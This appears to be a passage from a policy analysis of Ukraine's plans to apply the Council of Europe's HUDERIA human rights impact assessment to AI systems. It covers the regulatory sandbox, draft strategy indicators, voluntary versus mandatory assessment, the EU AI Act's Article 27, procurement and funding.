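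Artellence was the first company to finish. It analyses open-source data and has developed its own facial recognition system. Its work resembles that of the intelligence platform in the earlier trial, but there is no evidence that they are the same product. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *The first company successfully completed testing within the Sandbox* (2025) mentions technical, legal and business advice but not HUDERIA. Facial recognition is an obvious candidate for a human rights assessment, so even a short summary of whether one took place, and what it found, would have been informative. Company data in the sandbox are confidential and the experts sign non-disclosure agreements, so any assessment is unlikely to be published unless the company agrees.

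A rule change in December 2025 could make the assessments more useful. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine announced in *Sandbox is becoming more accessible for developers and startups* (2025) that sole traders and teams with only a concept could now apply. A team at that stage can still abandon a harmful idea before investing much in it.

The Council of Europe is now supporting the work in the sandbox, and its page *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* calls the project the "first large-scale national application of HUDERIA". This is more an ambition than a result, since in May 2026 the Council was still looking for experts to adapt the method to Ukraine, prepare guidance and support pilot assessments, according to its tender *Sandbox for AI and blockchain startups* (2026). The sandbox team is due to report to the Cabinet of Ministers by the end of 2026 and could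 then publish the number of HUDERIA assessments and how long they took.

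## The plan for a national online assessment and how to judge it

The ministry plans to put HUDERIA online by December 2027. The measure is part of a draft operational plan that sets tasks, deadlines and indicators for 2026–2028 and accompanies Ukraine's draft AI strategy to 2030. The measure's title refers to a national system of ethical governance and algorithmic transparency based on HUDERIA. To meet the indicator for this measure, however, the ministry only has to add a section to its website where developers can voluntarily assess AI systems, have ethical risks identified automatically and get recommendations on making their algorithms transparent.

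### Two drafts and no sign of approval

On 30 March, the Ministry of Digital Transformation invited comments on a first draft of the strategy in a notice, *The Path to AI Development by 2030* (2026). It also released an English version of the accompanying plan, *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*. In June it published a revised plan as a draft order of the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026) ("Operational plan of measures to implement the AI development strategy in 2026–2028").

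| Measure | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA section on the website | December 2027, no responsible body | December 2027, the ministry and, if it agrees, the Innovation Development Fund |
| AI bill submitted to the Cabinet | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Bill on a regulator submitted to the Cabinet | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| National classification of AI systems by risk | Absent | December 2028 |
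| Online test of companies' readiness for AI | Over 500 companies tested by December 2027 | Replaced by information materials |

Naming a responsible body makes it easier to know whom to ask about delays. The new risk classification is due a year after the HUDERIA website. If the website rates products as low, medium or high risk, a product could receive one rating in 2027 and a different one under the national classification in 2028. The ministry could avoid this by developing the website and the classification together.

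According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, only TELAS, an association of telecommunications operators, sent comments in the June consultation. They concerned foreign cloud services, overlapping regulators and state monopolies, and none addressed HUDERIA.

The Cabinet does not appear to have approved the strategy or the plan by early December 2026. The June draft leaves the order's date and number blank, and dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations* reported only that the Cabinet was preparing to approve the documents. December 2027 is therefore only a proposed deadline, and the ministry could still improve the indicator.

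### What an online questionnaire can do

The ministry could meet the indicator as soon as the page opens, before any developer has used it. The indicator's wording is also narrower than HUDERIA, since transparency is only one of the things an assessment should examine. For example, a bank could explain exactly how its software scores loan applications while the software still treats people from occupied regions unfairly.

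Other indicators in the two drafts are more demanding. In March the Ministry of Digital Transformation wanted more than 500 companies to complete its online readiness test, so it had already written a usage target for a very similar tool. The June draft requires at least 200 projects to go through the sandbox and at least 500 civil servants to finish a course on managing AI projects.

A good questionnaire would still help small companies. COBRA, the first element of HUDERIA, consists largely of questions and lists, which suit a website. A developer could choose a sector and see the rights most often at risk there, with examples in Ukrainian. The website could also explain the difference between scale and scope, two terms the ministry confused in its guidance.

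An online assessment cannot replace consulting the people a system affects. In the invented example of the tool for doctors' reports, the company compared error rates between patients only after talking to nurses. A website would have accepted an overall error rate of 1% unless its designers had thought to include a question about patients with impaired speech.

However, the website could make consultation harder to skip. It could mark an assessment as unfinished until the team recorded whom it consulted, what they said and what it changed as a result, or why it decided consultation was unnecessary. A team could invent the answers, but this would be riskier if it also had to publish a summary that the participants could read.

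The ministry must also decide whether to keep the answers. Companies will be more candid about their products' flaws if the website deletes their answers afterwards, but then nobody can tell how often companies use the website or what risks they find. A reasonable compromise would be to keep anonymous totals and let each company decide whether to share the rest.

Timing is another problem, because the ministry will probably have to build its forms before it sees the final versions of the Council of Europe's templates, which are due on 31 December 2027. The ministry should expect to revise the website in 2028.

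### Better signs of success

The following five indicators are suggestions and do not come from the ministry's plan:

| Sign of success | What to count | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments completed | Assessments that include every element the risks called for | Most could be of harmless products |
| Summaries published | Completed assessments with a public account of the risks, the consultation and the planned measures | Companies could publish only the flattering ones |
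| State systems covered | The share of AI systems in public services that were assessed before launch | An agency could define a system so narrowly that it seems harmless |
| Designs changed | Products that developers changed, restricted or abandoned because of an assessment | Developers could include changes they had already planned |
| Reviews repeated | The share of assessments that teams updated on time or after a major change | Teams could copy their old answers |

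Design changes are the best evidence that the assessments protect people, but they are the hardest to verify. Developers could help by reporting a measurement from before and after each change, such as the error rate for the worst-affected group. Completed assessments are easy to count, but their number is the weakest indicator of quality.

For state systems, coverage can be measured against the government's own targets. Under the Cabinet's June draft, at least 20 services on the national portal for electronic public services should use AI by December 2027. If agencies assessed 15 of the 20 before launch, coverage would be 75%. The draft also includes an "AI transparency panel", a section of the ministry's website with information about the algorithms in public services, due in December 2027. The ministry could publish a summary of each HUDERIA assessment there at little extra cost.

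The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's draft strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* ("Strategy for the development of AI in Ukraine to 2030"), sets a related target that 90% of users should consider the use of AI in state services safe, understandable and fair by 2030. Users' opinions are worth measuring but cannot replace the assessments. A service that wrongly refused one applicant in fifty could easily reach 90%, and some of those refused might never learn that the software had made a mistake.

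If the website opens just before the December 2027 deadline, reviewers will have little to count by then. They could still check whether it covers all four elements of HUDERIA, whether companies tested it without a mentor, and whether the ministry has committed to publishing usage figures. The five indicators would be more informative a year later, when the plan ends.

### Should the assessment stay voluntary?

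In a 2026 article, Anton Osmak found that Ukraine's intentions for HUDERIA remain only declarations and that the method is not part of its public administration. But in both versions of the strategy, the ministry lists the use of HUDERIA in various public-sector institutions among the steps Ukraine has already taken. It does not name the institutions in either version or describe any assessment they carried out.

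Osmak's finding is more convincing for public administration than for companies, at least until the ministry identifies a public body that has used the method. The documented activity has been with companies, through the 2024–2025 trial and the sandbox. "Declarative" is too harsh a word for that activity, although nobody has shown that the assessments improved the companies' products.

The Ministry of Digital Transformation defends the voluntary approach in its *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, the English version of its March draft. It wants to develop "a culture of self-regulation and voluntary compliance" before binding rules take effect, so that companies can adapt to European standards early. It cites official statistics showing that only 4.6% of Ukrainian enterprises used AI in 2025, and reports that smaller companies are uncertain what EU rules will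 require. The ministry regards failing to deploy AI widely as a significant strategic risk in itself, and warns that too much emphasis on avoiding risk could limit AI's benefits.

This is a good argument for not imposing a long, unfamiliar assessment on a company with ten employees. It is much weaker for the state's own systems, because people can rarely choose another provider for a public service, and the Cabinet could probably instruct ministries to assess their systems without waiting for an AI law. When Ukraine signed the Framework Convention, Deputy Minister Oleksandr Bornyakov said that AI would soon be part of Diia, the state's digital services platform, and Mriia, an educational app, according to The Gaze's *Ukraine Signs Council of Europe's Groundbreaking AI Convention*. Mriia had over 500,000 users by the start of 2026, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation says it personalises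 learning. An assessment could examine whether Mriia's recommendations hold some children back, such as those who missed months of school because of the war.

The ministry has nevertheless presented HUDERIA mainly as a tool for business. Odessa Journal reported at the time of the signing that the method would help companies voluntarily adapt to the treaty's standards.

Even a compulsory assessment would not hold anyone accountable unless someone outside the organisation could read the findings, question them and act on a bad answer. HUDERIA encourages publication but gives no outside body the power to demand an assessment or reject a poor one. If Ukraine made the method compulsory in this form, companies could comply by buying standard answers from a consultant. A better first step would be to require public bodies to publish an assessment before launching a system and to respond to objections.

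The June draft already calls for officials to approve a mandatory security assessment for state projects that use AI, along with a classification of training datasets by sensitivity, by December 2026. The measure is in the defence part of the plan, so it may not apply to ordinary public services. Still, the government evidently thinks it can require an assessment before a project starts when security is at stake.

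### The AI bill and the EU's own assessment

The ministry is due to submit an AI bill to the Cabinet by the end of December 2026. In June, the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) reported that the ministry had announced a move from self-regulation to a full AI law harmonised with EU rules. A working group under a parliamentary committee had held its first meeting. The ministry does not appear to have published the bill by early December, so it is not known whether the bill would require impact assessments or whether HUDERIA would count as one. Parliament must still pass the bill after it goes to the Cabinet. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *AI regulation* gives 2030 as the date for bringing Ukrainian legislation into line with EU standards.

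If Ukraine copies the EU AI Act closely, it will require something similar to the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the 2024 text requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out this assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The same rule applies to organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must all describe how they will use the system, whom it could affect, the likely harms, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority.

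The main difference is that the ministry is designing the Ukrainian website for developers, while Article 27 applies to the organisations that use the system. Suppose a Ukrainian company sells a city council in Poland software for ranking job applicants. The council would have to carry out the EU assessment, but it would need information from the company about errors and the groups they affect. The company could supply most of this quickly if it had done a thorough HUDERIA assessment. HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, and it gives consultation a larger role than the EU assessment does.

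The Act also requires the European Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for Article 27, including an automated tool. The ministry could design its website so that users can transfer their answers to the EU form, which would meet one of the trial participants' main requests.

The EU has postponed its restrictions on high-risk AI until December 2027, as Ekonomichna Pravda's *Щось пішло не так* ("Something went wrong") reported. Article 27 applies only to high-risk systems, so its assessment duty should also start that month, when the HUDERIA website is due. The delay gives Ukrainian companies more time to prepare but also makes waiting tempting.

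Ukraine will probably have an AI law before it has an AI regulator. The Cabinet's June draft schedules the bill on a regulator for June 2028, 18 months after the AI bill. The gap could close if the AI bill moves slowly through parliament or includes a long transition period. Otherwise, Ukraine could require assessments of AI systems without having a specialised authority to receive them, which the ministry wanted to avoid by starting with voluntary tools.

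### Procurement, the sandbox and defence

Public procurement could give companies a commercial reason to use HUDERIA, but the draft plan does not connect the two. By December 2028, the economy and digital ministries are to recommend standard supplier requirements, technical specifications and performance measures for buying AI. A library of specifications will be available on Prozorro, the state procurement platform. The ministries could ask bidders for a HUDERIA summary when a system affects important rights. They would have to limit this to riskier systems, because small suppliers might otherwise stop bidding. The Council of Europe's procurement guidelines are due a year before the ministries' recommendations and could serve as a starting point.

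The sandbox is the most practical place to test the website with real products, because its lawyers already provide HUDERIA assessments. The government wants to make the sandbox permanent by June 2028, after passing the necessary legislation, and to have tested at least 200 projects by then. The sandbox tested 15 in its first year, so it would have to test 185 more in two years, at about six times its initial pace. The Cabinet's draft strategy sets lower targets of 50 participating projects in 2028 and 200 in 2030, which would leave more time for each assessment.

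Defence systems are handled separately because the Framework Convention excludes national defence. The Ministry of Defence is to set up a working group on ethics and law by December 2027 and to train commanders and operators in the ethical use of AI. The risk classification due in 2028 will contain separate provisions for defence and security systems.

Some defence products will also be put to civilian use. The draft plan includes more flexible export controls to help developers sell defence technology on civilian and allied markets. Software that identifies vehicles in drone footage, for instance, could later monitor traffic or crowds. Its developer should carry out a HUDERIA assessment before the first civilian sale, because battlefield testing would not have covered privacy or the right to protest.

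### Who will pay

The government plans no additional budget money for the strategy. In its explanatory note, the Ministry of Digital Transformation expects public bodies to fund it from their existing budgets, international technical assistance and EU programmes. This may be enough for a new section of a website, but legal mentors and independent checks of assessments would cost more. The 2024–2025 trial relied on foreign donors.

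The Council of Europe is one possible source of funding, through the 2027–2030 action plan for Ukraine that it approved on 18 November 2026. Ukrinform's *Рада Європи схвалила план дій для України на 2027-2030 роки* (2026) puts the indicative budget at €70 million, which has to cover all the Council's work under the plan. According to h.ua's *Рада Європи затвердила План дій для України на 2027–2030 роки* (2026), the plan should launch in early 2027, and its four priorities are human rights, social inclusion, democratic institutions and an independent judiciary.

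None of the four is specifically about AI, so the AI priority that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced presumably comes under one of the broader headings. It is unclear whether the plan mentions HUDERIA or sets aside money for it. Even 1% of the budget would be €700,000 over four years, which could pay for mentors and for consulting the people affected by the riskiest systems.
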